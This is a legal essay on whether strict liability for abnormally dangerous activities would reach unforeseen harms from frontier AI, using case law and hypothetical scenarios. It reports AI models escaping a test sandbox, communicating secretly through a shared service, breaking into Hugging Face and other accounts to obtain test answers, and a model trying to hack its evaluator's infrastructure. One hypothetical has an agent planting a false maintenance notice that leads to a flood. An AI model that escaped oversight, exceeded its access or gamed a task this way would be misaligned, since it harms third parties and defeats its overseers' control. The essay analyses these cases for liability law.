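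Steven Shavell (2024), a law and economics scholar at Harvard, calls the condition a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common activity from strict liability, however dangerous. Shavell (2018) looked at the law of other countries and found that only the United States limits strict liability this way. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would have courts drop the common usage factor when they apply the rule to AI.

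Under the common-usage condition, strict liability may be available for a new activity while it is still uncommon, which is also when people know least about its dangers. As the activity spreads, it may come into common usage and no longer qualify. The Third Restatement's comments defend this partly by saying that an activity's acceptance tends to ease worries about it, and that people tolerate familiar risks more readily than new ones. But acceptance is poor evidence of safety if the harm takes many years to appear.

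### Which kinds of harm count?

A person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is not strictly liable for every injury it causes. Section 519(2) of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 29 of the Third Restatement, which also applies to negligence, limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious. For an abnormally dangerous activity, those are the risks that make it abnormally dangerous.

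Simons quotes the Second Restatement's example of a tame bear. If the bear mauls someone, the owner is liable however carefully he kept it. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful driver runs into it, the owner is not strictly liable for the driver's injuries. That is because people fear bears for biting and mauling, and hitting a sleeping cow would have been just as harmful to the driver.

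The dispute in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* began in May 1951, when a timber company started blasting a road through hills about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch in Washington State. Mother mink are very excitable while they are raising their young. When the blasts rattled their cages, they ran back and forth, and many of them killed their kittens. After the ranch had lost 35 or 40 kittens, its manager told the company. The company reduced its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting, because stopping for several weeks would have disrupted its logging.

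The trial judge awarded Foster $1,953.68 for the kittens that died after the warning, but the state's Supreme Court reversed it. Hamley wrote that blasting is ultrahazardous because flying debris, shaking ground and blasts of air can injure people and damage property. He found that the vibration at the distant ranch was no worse than the ordinary disturbances of life in the area, and he attributed the loss to the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink".

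The company already knew what its blasting was doing to the mink when the losses Foster sued over occurred, so the harm was foreseeable, but strict liability still did not cover it. In an earlier mink case, *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co* (1942), Utah's Supreme Court had relied more directly on foreseeability and held that nobody would have anticipated such behaviour by the mother mink. The scope rule in *Foster* is narrower than a foreseeability test, because a defendant can foresee a harm that has little to do with what makes the activity dangerous.

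This limit also makes it hard for victims to recover for a newly discovered kind of harm. A court classes an activity as abnormally dangerous because of certain known risks, and strict liability covers only the harm that comes from those risks. Suppose a blasting company's explosives leave a residue that later proves poisonous, though no chemist had suspected it. The residue was not among the risks that led courts to class blasting as abnormally dangerous. The victims could ask a court to describe the risk more broadly, as injury from the use of explosives, but Hamley's opinion offers little support for that.

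### Unexpected causes and other people's acts

A plaintiff can recover more easily when the harm is of the expected kind but comes about in an unexpected way. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, the defendant remains strictly liable even if the immediate cause was an animal, a force of nature, or another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct. An owner whose stored explosives blow up after a freak lightning strike must therefore pay damages. In England, the owner might escape liability under Rylands by pleading an act of God. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the drafters took no position on harm that a third person causes intentionally.

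Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund concerned that open question. On December 7, 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine north of Anchorage, damaging buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the magazine a day or two earlier. The owners of the damaged buildings sued the companies that leased and ran the magazine.

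The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies strictly liable. Matthews thought that storing this much explosive in a suburban area would probably qualify as abnormally dangerous under the six factors. But he refused to apply them to explosives because weighing the degree of risk and the suitability of the place looked too much like a negligence inquiry. More than a century of decisions had already settled that people who store explosives must pay for the damage when the explosives go off. Justice Rabinowitz agreed with the result but preferred to use the six factors. By contrast, NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, a New Mexico jury instruction, applies strict liability to using explosives but requires negligence or nuisance for a claim about storing them.

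The companies argued that the thieves' deliberate act should end their liability. Matthews replied that storing explosives is dangerous because they may explode, which is what happened. Making liability depend on whether the companies had foreseen "the precise details of the intervening cause" would, he said, defeat the purpose of the rule.

Matthews still gave foreseeability a role. He borrowed a test from negligence, under which an intervening act ends liability if it seems "highly extraordinary" in hindsight. The thieves' act did not meet that test. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before, and criminals quite often destroy a building to cover up a theft. An unprecedented form of sabotage might have been a harder case, even if it had caused the same damage.

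Washington's courts have been more favorable to defendants. In New Meadows, the majority said that strict liability should not apply when an outside force beyond the defendant's control intervenes, such as the contractor who hit the gas pipe. In Klein v Pyrodyne (1991), a case about a firework that injured spectators, the same court declined to follow section 522. It held that another person's act relieves the defendant of strict liability only if the act was unforeseeable in relation to the danger. A defendant in Washington can therefore still argue that another person's act was unforeseeable after a judge has found the activity abnormally dangerous.

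### Why make careful people pay?

The main economic argument for strict liability concerns the activity level, meaning how much people do something, if they do it at all. Posner illustrated it with Guille v Swan (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a vegetable garden in New York City and a crowd trampled the crops while rushing to help him. Balloonists of the time had little control over where they landed, so they could not prevent such accidents by being careful, but they could fly somewhere less crowded, fly less often or give up flying.

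A court deciding a negligence case rarely considers whether the defendant should have carried on the activity at all. Simons explains that judges and juries find this question very difficult, so they concentrate on how carefully the defendant behaved. A careful balloonist therefore pays nothing for trampled vegetables and has no financial reason to fly elsewhere. Under strict liability he must pay every time, so he will compare the pleasure of the flight with the damage it is likely to do, but he can do this only if he has some idea of the likely damage.

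The Third Restatement gives more weight to fairness, and criticises Posner's opinion in Indiana Harbor for leaving out ethical arguments for strict liability. The best-known fairness argument, from George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), is that people should pay for harm when they expose others to a danger much greater than, or different in kind from, the danger they face in return. Two pilots flying near each other create roughly equal risks, so neither has a special complaint if they collide without negligence. A family living under the flight path does not endanger the pilot, so it has a much stronger claim if the plane falls on its house.

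This argument explains some of the law quite well. Most drivers endanger one another, while a blasting company endangers neighbours who do not blast. But Simons points out that a pedestrian who never drives faces serious danger from cars and creates hardly any in return, and American law still makes her prove negligence. The argument's result depends on whether one compares drivers with other drivers or with pedestrians.

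Simons finds a related argument in the Third Restatement's comments, which say that those who benefit from a dangerous activity should pay for its accidents. Section 24(a) follows this idea by denying strict liability to people who approach the danger for their own benefit. If a lion escapes from a zoo and injures someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but an injured visitor must prove negligence. But it is hard to say who benefits. Blasting, for example, lowers the cost of buildings for everybody, and even the neighbours may gain something.

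Neither fairness argument fully answers the objection that it is unfair to hold someone liable for a danger nobody could have known about. A company that chooses to blast understands the danger and can decide whether the profit is worth the damage, but a company that could not have known its activity was dangerous never made that choice. The Third Restatement's comments partly support the objection. They justify strict liability for blasting on the ground that the company chose, for its own advantage, to carry on an activity "that it knows to be inevitably risky", and they treat knowledge of the danger as strengthening the case for liability. Fletcher himself accepted unavoidable ignorance of a risk as an excuse.

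Chief Justice Saufley, dissenting in Dyer, objected on more practical grounds. For more than 50 years, Maine's businesses and insurers had expected blasters to pay only if they were negligent. She thought the court was changing that rule without any evidence that the change was needed or how it would affect the state's economy. The majority had pointed out that blasters already had to carry liability insurance, so their costs should not rise much. Insurers find it harder to cover a danger that nobody has recognised, because they have no past claims on which to base a price.

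The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim could not have known of the danger either, did not create it and earned nothing from it. Matthews used this comparison in Yukon to explain why the law places the loss on the business. Strict liability also carries less blame than negligence, since a court can order compensation without finding that the defendant should have behaved differently. These are good reasons for making a company pay for an unforeseeable accident in an activity it knew to be dangerous. They are less convincing when nobody could have known of the danger, because the company had no reason to set money aside, buy insurance or reconsider the activity.

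American law mostly avoids that harder case by requiring some foreseeable danger before strict liability applies. It is less clear about a company that has good reason to think its activity could do serious harm but cannot say what the harm would be or how it would happen. Such a company has more warning than the tannery in Cambridge Water but less than a firm that stores dynamite. Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk of physical harm, but its wording does not settle how specific that foresight must be.

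## Would a court apply that label to frontier AI today?

A court would probably not apply the label to most of what a frontier AI developer does. Courts apply it to activities, not to technologies, so a plaintiff's chances would depend on what the company was doing. They would be best if a highly capable model had escaped from the company's own tests and injured someone, and worst if a criminal had misused a model whose weights the company had published. In Siegler, hauling thousands of gallons of petrol along a highway was abnormally dangerous, but driving with a few gallons in the tank would not have been.

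### Which activity?

Adjusting a model's weights in training hurts nobody by itself. But developers also let unfinished models act on computers, to train them and to test what they can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental OpenAI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. Running unfinished models in this way is the activity most like blasting, because the company does the dangerous thing itself, with no customer between it and the victim.

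The same is true when a developer uses a model internally. Ramakrishnan explains that developers do this mainly to speed up and eventually automate AI research, but also to test and monitor other models.

Storing weights looks a little like storing explosives, since a thief might get at them, but stolen weights do no harm until somebody runs the model, whereas explosives can go off in storage. In Yukon, the companies that ran the magazine had to pay after thieves blew it up. To apply the label to storing weights, a judge would have to go further than Yukon did and count the thief's later use of the model as part of the danger of storing it. Ramakrishnan also cites Bridges v Parrish (2013), in which North Carolina's Supreme Court said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous thing does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else uses it illegally.

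When a developer sells access to a model, customers send instructions over the internet and the model usually runs on computers the developer owns or rents. The developer could say that only the customer is using the model, much as the escaped prisoner used the gun in Burkett. A plaintiff could answer that a contractor who blasts wherever the customer asks is still blasting. The contractor comparison seems better when the model itself carries out an attack, and the gun comparison when it only gives a criminal advice.

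Publishing a model's weights is closest to selling a gun, because anyone can then copy, alter and run the model without the developer's further involvement.

These differences make a single answer for "AI" unlikely. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation may each suit different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. A legislature could ignore these distinctions. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous.

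### The case for the label

The best-known argument for applying the existing rule is in law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he first circulated in January 2024. A later version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, will appear in the Oregon Law Review.

Weil applies the Third Restatement's two conditions. He thinks training and deploying frontier models clearly fall outside common usage, at least for now, because they take so much computing power. He expects controversy over whether they meet the condition about risk, but thinks the evidence shows that reasonable care may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether the cause is a criminal or a model that pursues aims its developer never intended.

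Weil's argument about reasonable care, in the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, is that the techniques for making models behave as their developers intend are imperfect and may not work on more powerful systems. He quotes a letter to California legislators in which Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If that is right, a developer could follow every established practice and still release a dangerous model. In *Indiana Harbor*, by contrast, Posner did not doubt that the precautions for tank cars were adequate.

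Weil writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that strict liability is not the likely result of "a mechanical application of existing doctrine". Still, he objected when a critic said that even he thought it "super unlikely" that advanced AI would meet the legal definition. He thinks courts should extend the category to these systems if the evidence persuades them that the systems could cause human extinction, and that doing so would fit the reasons for having the category. This is mainly an argument about what judges ought to do, and his view of what they would do with the existing tests is not far from that of his opponents.

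In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) starts from developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He argues that advanced AI therefore creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, which is the usual reason for imposing strict liability on blasting. He would let victims recover their whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. He admits that the argument is no "slam-dunk".

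The OpenAI incident, which Porcaro calls a perfect example, may be a better example of negligence. By his own account, OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The California complaint similarly blames a flawed test environment and poor oversight. Under the third factor of the Second Restatement, a judge would ask how much danger remains after reasonable care, and an accident in a badly run test is weak evidence of that. Porcaro also mentions more useful evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing models, reported that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. A plaintiff would want more evidence like this from tests that experts had designed carefully, preferably showing how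 often such attempts succeed.

Henson applies the six factors to a much more modest system, a tool that uses patient data to select people for extra medical care and that favoured White patients over Black patients. She thinks its use arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. The example shows that less advanced systems can also hurt people, but her conclusion is hard to reconcile with *New Meadows*, where even leaking gas did not carry enough risk after reasonable care. A hospital can check whom the tool selects and compare patients' medical needs. Henson recognises that the present test does not fit AI well, and would drop the factors on common usage and on whether the activity suits its location.

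### Danger from the maker or the user?

Ramakrishnan's main doctrinal objection is that courts have generally applied strict liability to the users of highly dangerous things, not to their sellers or distributors. He relies on Burkett and on the Third Restatement's comments, which say that the danger of guns lies in "their improper use", not in their sale. A developer would invoke the same principle whenever a customer misused a model it had released.

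Weil thinks guns differ from AI in an important way, because no manufacturer can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and leave the rest alone. Developers' ability to reduce misuse is a good reason for them to face some liability, but it can also weaken the case for labeling frontier AI abnormally dangerous. If good safeguards would prevent most misuse, a judge may conclude that negligence law can deal with developers who leave them out. Weil has to show both that developers can reduce the danger and that much of it remains when they have done their best.

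The objection about sellers is much weaker when a model escapes during testing. Nobody has bought the model, and it is doing the task the company gave it, though not in the way the company wanted. Ramakrishnan stresses that serious risks can arise before any release, and describes the July incident as the first known escape of a misaligned model from a frontier company's internal use. His other two objections, about common usage and the spread of dangerous capabilities, would still apply.

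Ramakrishnan also considers a narrower rule, under which strict liability would cover only harm from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. The ability to design a new pathogen without human help might count, but the ability to send e-mails very efficiently would not, even if a criminal used it to spread malware. He doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably has a dangerous capability, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code does, or one that finds them only in simple code. In his view the three differ only in how much risk they create, and negligence law already takes account of that.

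Judges do draw such lines, however. The petrol in an ordinary car differs from the load in Siegler only in quantity, and courts have managed to distinguish the two. A rule based on capabilities poses a more serious problem for a victim of an unknown hazard, because it works best for capabilities that somebody has already thought to test for.

### Is frontier AI in common usage?

A court could read "common usage" as referring to using AI, which more than a billion people do, or to training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do.

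Training a frontier model is extremely uncommon if the court counts the people who carry on the activity, as the first Restatement did for explosives. But under the Third Restatement's broader reading, a developer that sells access to hundreds of millions of customers could argue that its activity is common, like that of a town's only gas supplier. Its customers use the model at work and at home and accept its risks along with its benefits.

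That argument is reasonable for a chatbot already on the market, but much weaker for an experimental model, which has no customers yet. Similarly, a gas company testing a new explosive fuel behind its depot could hardly argue that the test was a common activity because the whole town had gas cookers. The distinction between marketed and experimental models helps the plaintiff in the same cases where the objection about sellers is weakest.

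The answer also depends on the state, because a judge who follows the Second Restatement could find that frontier AI is in common usage and still label it abnormally dangerous if the danger is great enough.

Ramakrishnan expects common usage to become a bigger obstacle as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very good at hacking, was "not a special model". Clark predicted that other companies would soon have similar models and that Chinese open-source models would match them within a year and a half. Weil's claim that frontier AI is uncommon applies only to "current technology".

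But the frontier also moves, so if a court describes the activity as building models that can hack, many companies will soon be doing it. If it instead describes the activity as training a model more capable than any before it, only a few companies will ever be doing it at once. The narrower description also covers the models whose behaviour people have had the least time to study. Its drawback for plaintiffs is that a model stops being at the frontier within months, when many people may still be using it and some of its dangers may not yet be known.

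### Physical harm

Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a risk of physical harm, and the Second Restatement refers to harm to people, land or personal property. Henson accepts this limit. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of financial loss or stolen data, though he thinks the rule could extend to those harms.

The limit excludes most of what escaped AI agents did in 2026. Porcaro calls the theft of data from Hugging Face fairly benign. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit organisations filed against five developers in November, lists several other incidents. Agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the police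 in Philadelphia and got round a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. None of the descriptions mentions an injury or damaged property, although these are serious intrusions and the organisations affected may have spent a lot of money dealing with them.

A judge must first decide whether the activity threatens physical harm, and the victim must then show that she suffered it. Suppose a judge holds that testing models able to attack power grids is abnormally dangerous. If an escaped model cuts the electricity and a hospital patient dies, her family could rely on the ruling, but a company that lost only its customer list could not, because that loss is not physical.

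Some cases fall between physical harm and purely financial loss. The worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' example ruined millions of machines, which counts as damage to personal property. If it had only erased files, and the machines worked again once their owners reinstalled the software, a court might call the loss purely financial. Porcaro thinks judges are most likely to extend the rule where an attack on computers has physical consequences, though they would not need to extend it to cover the harm to the patient.

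### Proving a danger that nobody has identified

Under section 20, the plaintiff must also show that the danger was foreseeable. She can cite many general warnings, many of them from the developers themselves. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The nonprofits use these statements in a claim about unfair business practices, but the statements would be just as useful in a strict liability claim, because a company that had warned investors of a catastrophe would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

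These warnings are limited evidence, because a judge needs to know how dangerous the defendant's own activity is. Amodei was estimating how the future of AI as a whole might turn out, not the chance that one company's training run would hurt somebody this year. Records of past accidents are better evidence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is strong evidence that another loss of control was foreseeable, but weaker evidence of a danger to life and property, because the known incidents have mostly been break-ins to computer systems.

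Good evidence of foreseeable danger also makes the label less necessary. California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and the weaknesses of its test environment. A victim who could prove that, and who had suffered a kind of harm that negligence law compensates, would probably win a negligence claim without needing strict liability.

Strict liability helps plaintiffs most when the general danger was known and the company took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a developer tests a model in a sandbox that outside experts have inspected and approved. The model escapes through a flaw none of them knew about and disables the controls at a chemical plant, causing an explosion that kills a worker. A negligence claim fails because the developer was not careless. But by late 2026 anyone in the industry could foresee that such a model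 might escape and attack other systems, and a judge could find that enough to meet section 20. The worker's family would not have to show that the flaw or the explosion was foreseeable.

By contrast, a claim over a wholly unidentified hazard fails under section 20 for much the same reason that it fails in negligence. Suppose a company releases a small translation model that every expert considers harmless, and it injures people through some effect that no researcher had imagined. The public warnings concerned far more powerful systems, so they would not help the victims.

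Henson's argument suggests a way round this. She favours strict liability for AI partly because its creators do not know what it can do, which makes foreseeability almost impossible to apply. She compares AI with nuclear energy, whose developers also recognised an enormous capacity for harm that they did not fully understand. The comparison is only partly convincing. When Congress set up a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957, people had known since Hiroshima that radiation could kill. They were unsure how likely an accident was and how far the harm would spread, but they knew what kind of harm it could cause.

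In his essay, Weil argues that courts should apply the label to creating "powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand". The power is a reason to expect that a failure could be serious, and the lack of understanding is a reason to doubt that careful work will prevent it. Lack of understanding alone would be a weak argument, because many new things that people don't understand turn out to be harmless. A judge who accepted Weil's argument could find the danger foreseeable without a list of the ways the model might fail.

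Weil compares developers to people who keep tigers. But tigers are known to be dangerous, even if a particular one has always been gentle. A new frontier model is more like an animal of a newly discovered species, some of whose relatives have bitten people. The behaviour of earlier models is a reason for caution, but a judge would still have to decide how much it proves about the new one. Weil himself keeps a foreseeability requirement, since he describes strict liability as covering "all foreseeable harms" that arise from the activity's inherent danger.

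### The courts so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any activity of a frontier developer is abnormally dangerous. In July, Porcaro thought someone would eventually raise the argument. The largest lawsuits since then have relied mainly on other legal grounds.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares). The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also rely on unfair competition law, and want a court to block further development of frontier models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and their complaints share long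 passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November and that no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

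A judge can decide the unfair competition and nuisance claims without ruling on whether AI development is abnormally dangerous, but the evidence may still matter to later plaintiffs. Proof that even careful testing cannot contain a frontier model would support a claim for strict liability, while proof that OpenAI was simply careless would suggest that negligence law is enough.

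## Which unforeseen AI harms would strict liability reach?

Strict liability would reach most AI accidents that happen in an unforeseen way, but few that cause an unforeseen kind of harm. People call both "unforeseeable", and they also use the word when a known fault causes harm at an unpredictable time or when something everybody believed was safe causes harm. A victim's chances of recovering damages differ greatly among these four situations.

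To compare them, suppose that American courts already treat the testing of powerful experimental agents as abnormally dangerous and that English courts have extended Rylands v Fletcher beyond interests in land, though neither has happened. Suppose too that each victim can prove that the model caused her injury. Whether she wins then depends mostly on what the developer could have foreseen.

### A known failure at an unknown time

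A developer lets an experimental agent drive trucks around a yard next to a public road. The developer's records show that the agent ignores the command to stop about once in 10,000 trips. The engineers cannot work out why or predict on which trip it will happen next. A truck then breaks through the fence and injures a cyclist.

Negligence law works fairly well here because the company can put numbers into the Learned Hand formula. If the chance of an accident is 0.0001 per trip and the average accident would do $5 million of harm, the expected loss is $500 a trip. A safety driver costs $200 a trip and prevents 99 out of 100 accidents, so a company that goes without one is negligent. With the driver on board, the expected loss falls to $5 a trip. If a steel barrier would stop the remaining accidents but cost $50 a trip, the company can lawfully leave it out. If the driver then fails to stop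 a truck and it hits a cyclist, the cyclist gets nothing, even though the company knew that this would happen sooner or later.

Under *Rylands* after *Cambridge Water*, the company would have to pay her with or without the driver. Injury from a runaway truck is a foreseeable kind of harm, and nobody needs to have foreseen when it would happen. The Third Restatement should lead to the same result, though this depends heavily on the assumption that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Section 20 requires a highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care. At one accident per million trips, the risk of each trip seems as small as that from a well-kept gas pipe in *New Meadows*, but a company that makes ten million trips a year should expect ten accidents a year. Section 20 does not specify whether a judge should count the risk by the trip or by the year.

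### A known kind of harm by an unexpected path

Another developer tests agents skilled at hacking. Everyone in the industry knows that such an agent could damage a waterworks or a power station if it escaped, so the developer cuts the test machines off from the internet and hires outside experts to look for gaps, and they find none. But the agent hides a false maintenance notice in its test results, which the developer sends to a water company that helped design the test. An engineer there follows the notice and opens a valve, which floods a row of shops.

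A flood is one of the harms the developer was guarding against, so the shopkeepers would have little trouble with scope of liability. As in Hughes v Lord Advocate, it would not matter that nobody could have foreseen how the harm came about. Breach would be harder to prove, because they would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken before the flood, and the experts had already closed every way out they could think of. Checking test results for false notices seems obvious only in hindsight.

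Neither strict liability rule requires the shopkeepers to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under Cambridge Water, the developer is liable because flooding was a foreseeable kind of damage, and its careful containment is no defence. It is also liable under the Third Restatement, because the activity's danger was foreseeable and flooding is among the risks that made it abnormally dangerous. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, the engineer's innocent mistake should not excuse the developer either, though in Washington State the developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

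### A new kind of harm from a dangerous activity

Any example of an unrecognised harm is bound to sound far-fetched, because somebody has usually thought of the plausible ones already. Suppose a hacking agent escapes and, instead of attacking anything, holds long written conversations with thousands of strangers. Months later, doctors find that some of these people have developed seizures and trace the seizures to the way the agent adapted its sentences to each reader, an effect no scientist had thought possible.

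Even if the developer had carelessly left the test machines connected to the internet, it would probably not be liable in negligence for the seizures. It could have foreseen damage to machinery but not seizures from reading, and The Wagon Mound limits liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. Cambridge Water applies the same limit to strict liability under Rylands v Fletcher. The victims' best hope is to persuade the court to describe the harm more broadly, as personal injury.

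English judges have disagreed about how broadly to define the kind of harm that must be foreseeable. In Tremain v Pike (1969), a farm worker caught leptospirosis, a rare infection that rats spread in their urine. The judge thought that even if the farmer should have foreseen rat bites, this disease was a different kind of harm, and the worker lost. In Page v Smith (1995), a driver was physically unhurt in a collision but said that it had brought back his chronic fatigue syndrome. The House of Lords held by three to two that it was enough for the other driver to have foreseen some personal injury, whether physical or psychiatric. The agent's readers could rely on Page v Smith, but they only exchanged messages with the agent and were never exposed to the dangers the developer knew about, whereas Mr Page had been in a car crash, where physical injury is foreseeable.

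Under the Third Restatement, the result may depend on why the court called the testing abnormally dangerous. If the judge relied on evidence that escaped agents attack machinery, the seizures fall outside section 29's limit on the scope of liability, much as the dead mink fell outside a similar limit in *Foster*. If the judge instead accepted Gabriel Weil's argument that the danger lies in creating powerful systems nobody understands, the victims could argue that the risk of surprising injuries is what made the activity dangerous. That argument is reasonable, and it gives plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to seek a broadly worded ruling in the earliest cases. A judge may still hesitate, because section 29 would exclude little if it allowed liability for every surprising injury.

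### Harm from an activity nobody thought dangerous

A small company sells a model that removes background noise from phone calls. Engineers, doctors and regulators consider it harmless. After three years, researchers discover that the processed sound has damaged the hearing of one in 500 regular users, at volumes everyone had believed safe.

These users lose under all three rules. A reasonable company would not have tested for an effect no specialist suspected, so this company was not negligent. Lord Bingham's version of *Rylands* in *Transco* applies only to things the defendant should have recognised as exceptionally dangerous, and *Cambridge Water* separately requires a foreseeable kind of damage. Section 20 defines an abnormally dangerous activity partly by its foreseeable risk, so cleaning up phone calls does not qualify. A ruling that testing powerful agents is dangerous would not help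 these users. Even the Indian rule in *M.C. Mehta* covers only hazardous or inherently dangerous industries.

The company is protected only while the danger is unknown. Once somebody reports a cluster of cases, a company that keeps selling the model unchanged risks liability in negligence for later injuries. The people injured earlier, whose injuries revealed the danger, still get nothing.

### Where strict liability makes the most difference

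The table compares the likely results, on the assumptions above.

| What nobody could foresee | AI example | Negligence | Rylands after Cambridge Water | Third Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a known failure would happen | A truck ignores the command to stop | Liable only if the developer left out a precaution worth its cost | Liable | Liable if enough risk remains despite reasonable care |
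| How a known kind of harm would come about | A false notice in test results leads to a flood | Usually not liable | Liable | Liable in most states |
| The kind of harm, though the activity was known to be dangerous | An escaped agent's messages cause seizures | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless the court describes the harm very broadly | Probably not liable, unless the court defined the danger very broadly |
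| That the activity was dangerous at all | Noise removal damages hearing | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Strict liability helps victims most when a known kind of harm comes about in an unexpected way. When the failure itself is known, victims can already win a negligence claim if the developer left out a precaution worth its cost. Strict liability then adds only the accidents that were too unlikely, or not costly enough, to justify a further precaution. When the harm comes about in an unexpected way, victims have no precaution to point to, so they cannot prove breach whether the damage is $50,000 or $5 billion. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the whole loss.

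Accidents of this sort may well be common with AI. Developers know that agents sometimes cheat, deceive people and break into computers, but are much worse at predicting how. A sceptic could reply that strict liability adds less than it seems to, because a court might find the developer negligent for lacking a general safeguard, such as a person who checks everything that leaves the laboratory. Such a finding would help some plaintiffs, but under negligence the court would still have to decide how much general caution is reasonable.

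The line between an unexpected path and a new kind of harm is also somewhat blurry. In the Wagon Mound case, the Privy Council could have called the fire an unexpected way for spilled oil to damage a wharf, and the wharf's owner would then have had a good claim. Instead, it treated fire and fouling as different kinds of damage, and the owner lost. Lawyers for an AI developer would describe the harm as narrowly as possible, and under either strict rule the case might depend on whether the judge agreed.

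### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented real example is from July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend. Staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind it.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

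OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller timeline. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed that an agent was accessing the internet when it should not have been able to. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but the people leading that work did not realise that the agents had been using the service to communicate with one another. The agents got onto the internet again and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on the company's network. Staff connected it with Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced its part in the incident the next day.

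The California Attorney General's complaint describes the last stage differently. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both versions, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack without OpenAI's help.

The models also affected outside companies other than Hugging Face. OpenAI found that they had used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other online services. They used two of the accounts to support the attack and only read material in the other two. In its August report, OpenAI named one affected platform, the cloud company Modal, where an agent had taken over part of a customer's application. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

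The known losses are fairly modest. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company later said the models had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material. OpenAI said that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, but that its own customers' data was unaffected. Neither company reported any injury or broken equipment, and neither gave a figure for the cost.

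### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that "the industry has been forecasting". This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, because a forecast that criminals would attack companies with AI agents doesn't quite cover an attack caused by a developer's own test. When Hugging Face made the comparison, nobody had yet told it where the attack came from, and it thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one.

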